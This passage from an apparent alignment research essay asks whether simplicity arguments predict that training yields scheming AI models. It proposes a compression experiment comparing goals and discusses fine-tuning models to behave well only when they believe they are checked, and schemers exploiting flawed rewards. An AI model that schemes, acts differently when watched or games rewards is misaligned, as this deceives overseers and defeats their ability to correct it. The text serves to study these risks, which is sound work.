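Their result concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. Researchers can also inspect a network's weights, and if the goal sat in a separate part, as in Hubinger's picture, they could compress that part on its own. Belrose and Pope doubt that such a part exists. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules, and a planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that the present goal doesn't need. They regard talk of goals as a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. If they are right, the length of a goal is just the length of the behaviour we attribute to it.

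People can agree on what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that we must share assumptions about wants and rationality that we could not have learned from observation alone. An experimenter can make such assumptions explicitly by deciding beforehand which answers count as pursuing which goal.

### A design for a paired comparison

The best case for compression rests on a more modest experiment, proposed here because nobody appears to have published it. The experiment would measure which of two behaviours takes fewer bits to add to a particular pretrained model. This is the conditional complexity that Vergara-Browne and colleagues define, applied to two partly overlapping tasks. Bob already has the pretrained model, so the 14 billion bits drop out of the comparison. The set-up also builds in Hubinger's assumption that both models share the same knowledge and planning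 ability.

Suppose an assistant recommends products from a list. Goal A is to recommend the cheapest product, and goal B is to recommend the one at the top of the list. In the shared situations the cheapest product is at the top, so both goals call for the same answer. In the diverging situations the cheapest product is somewhere else in the list.

1. Alice chooses a pretrained model, several codecs, a target score and a fixed amount of computing time for each search, all before she trains anything.
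2. She fine-tunes 20 copies towards A and 20 towards B, using both kinds of situation. Each copy trained towards A has a partner trained towards B, with the same seed and the same product lists in the same order. Only the right answers differ.
3. She compresses what each copy has learned into a prompt, a set of training examples and an adapter, for a receiver who has the pretrained model.
4. She accepts a description only if the model that Bob builds from it gives the right answers for its goal at least 95% of the time, on new shared situations and separately on new diverging ones.
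5. She compares the accepted lengths pair by pair, and separately for each codec.

Suppose the adapters take 3,000 bits on average for A and 3,120 for B, and that the lengths vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 150 bits. If the variation is independent, the average difference over 20 pairs has a standard error of 47 bits, so the 120-bit gap is about 2.5 standard errors. To detect a 10-bit gap with a standard error of 5 bits, Alice needs about 1,800 pairs, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible with a small model. If she compared whole files whose lengths had a standard deviation of 50 million bits, she would need 200 trillion pairs for the same precision.

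The average describes what each codec usually achieves. The shortest accepted description for each goal is also worth recording, because it is her tightest upper bound.

More seeds reduce the noise, but they don't remove a difference in slack. Alice can test for one with two controls. In the first, she trains two groups of copies towards the same goal and checks that the gap between them is close to zero. In the second, she adds a known number of bits to goal A. She draws 20 names at random from 1,000 customers and trains the assistant to recommend the most expensive product to these 20 and the cheapest to everyone else. There are about 2¹³⁸ ways to choose the 20 names, so this behaviour should take roughly 138 more bits than plain A, and for most such lists no code can do much better. With 5 names the extra length is about 43 bits, and with 80 it is about 398. She has to test the chosen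 customers separately, or the assistant could ignore them and still score 95%. If a codec's gaps don't grow roughly in step with these figures, Alice can't trust it to measure the gap between A and B.

Passing both controls would not prove that the slack is equal for A and B, because a codec might compress lists of names well and positions in a list badly. But the controls rule out some of the worst failures, and agreement between very different codecs would make the rest less likely.

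### What the results would mean

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The same goal is shorter under every codec and in several pretrained models, by more than the same-goal control allows | Models of this kind probably need fewer bits to adopt that goal |
| The order changes with the codec | The ranking reflects the codecs, and the question stays open |
| The gap is no larger than in the same-goal control | Any true gap is probably below the experiment's resolution, which may still be more than 10 bits |
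| One goal is shorter in only one pretrained model | That model probably contained more of the goal already |

Comparing goals that are only about shopping would not bear on scheming. A more relevant version, which wouldn't require anyone to build a schemer, would test Hubinger's claim that the description of a well-meaning model gets longer as what its developers want gets more complex. Alice could pick increasingly complicated goals whose content the pretrained model has already learned, from "answer in short sentences" to "follow the Chicago Manual of Style". If the conditional length rises steeply with the complexity of the goal, that supports Hubinger. If it hardly rises, because the model needs only a pointer to something it has learned, that supports Carlsmith's view that a schemer's simpler goal shortens the description very little.

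A comparison with a scheming model is harder to interpret. Researchers could fine-tune a model to behave well when it believes someone will check its work and to pursue another goal otherwise, much as Kane and colleagues did with their hidden behaviours. But such a model might store the rule "misbehave when nobody is looking", whereas Hubinger's schemer stores only a long-term goal and works out how to behave from that. The fine-tuned model could therefore have a longer description than a real schemer would. Finding that it was longer than the well-meaning model would be weak evidence against Hubinger's argument, while finding that it was shorter would be stronger evidence for it.

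In another respect, the design is fairer than the argument it tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that people who appeal to simplicity usually consider the goal in isolation and leave out the other weights involved in pursuing it. Alice's message has to include everything the pretrained model lacks, so any extra machinery a schemer needs for deciding when to defect makes the message longer.

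The design also compares only one goal with another, while the argument concerns whole classes of goals. Under a prior that halves with each additional bit, 1,000 schemers' goals of 20 bits each have about the same total probability as a single 10-bit goal. So even if a schemer's simplest goal were several bits longer than the developers' goal, schemers as a group could still be more probable, and nobody can measure enough pairs of goals to rule this out.

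### Whether training picks the shorter goal

Knowing that goal B is shorter than goal A doesn't tell Alice which one training will produce. She can find out by fine-tuning new copies only on situations where the goals agree, then checking which goal each copy pursues in situations where they differ. If the probability halved with each extra bit, a 10-bit gap would lead to the longer goal in about one run in 1,000. If 250 runs in 1,000 end with the longer goal, the odds favor the shorter one by only 3 to 1, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 bits.

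She can convert frequencies into bits like this for any training method and any pair of goals, which is trivial simplicity again. The result becomes informative when she compares it with the code lengths. If she repeats both experiments on many pairs of goals and the gaps measured by the codecs match the gaps implied by the frequencies, the codecs have captured something that training responds to. If they don't match, either the codecs are poor or training doesn't favour short descriptions in that sense, and she would need to test other codecs to tell which.

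The closest published test is in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, and it concerns features of images instead of goals. They assume that a network learns whichever solution p minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of its description, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that it needs compared with the true source of the labels. As in any two-part code, a simpler solution wins while data are scarce, and one that fits better takes over at

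N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

where the subscript 1 marks the simpler solution.

They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task is to say whether a digit is below or above 5. Each picture offers three clues. The digit's shape is the real one, its colour is easier to learn but unreliable, and a small watermark is highly predictive but requires the network to memorise a set of random patterns, whose number they can vary. They estimated L(p) with a prequential code. As the amount of data grew, the networks moved between solutions along the same path as the best two-part code. More data helped at first because the colour stopped being worth relying on. With enough data, though, the watermark became worth memorising, and a network that relies on it can fail when the watermarks change. So code lengths estimated separately can predict what a network will learn, at least for these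 clues.

Hubinger has in mind two goals that fit the training data equally well. D₁ − D₂ is then zero, and the formula predicts that the shorter goal wins however much data there is. But with a million training examples, a longer goal can make up for 10 extra bits of length by fitting the data better by just 0.00001 bits per example. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also models a network's choice of strategy as odds that weigh loss against complexity, but it replaces the number of examples with a smaller effective number because training uses data inefficiently. If the effective number were a tenth of the real one, the longer goal would need an advantage of 0.0001 bits per example, which is still tiny.

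Small differences in fit seem likely in practice. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model that wants exactly what its developers intended will lose some reward whenever the reward signal is flawed, because it won't exploit the flaw. A schemer can also lose reward, for example if it misbehaves in a staged test that it mistakes for a real opportunity and training then corrects it. Neither effect depends much on the length of the goal, and either could outweigh the effect of length.

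Other pressures also act on models that fit equally well. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which slows a model down. A schemer that only pursues reward in training may lose the unused parts of its motivation and come to want only reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that models that seek reward or their own influence share the advantage usually claimed for schemers, namely a single goal that applies in every context. *Physics of RL* adds that training may favour a motivation because it improves the score more quickly, whatever its length.

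The order of events during training may also matter more than the length of the final description. Hubinger describes both possibilities and leans only slightly towards the view that different runs converge on the same simple solution. His evidence for this view includes grokking, but he also notes that copies of the language model BERT behaved very differently on new tasks after fine-tuning on identical data. The parity experiment described earlier is also evidence against convergence, since gradient descent from random weights missed a far shorter solution.
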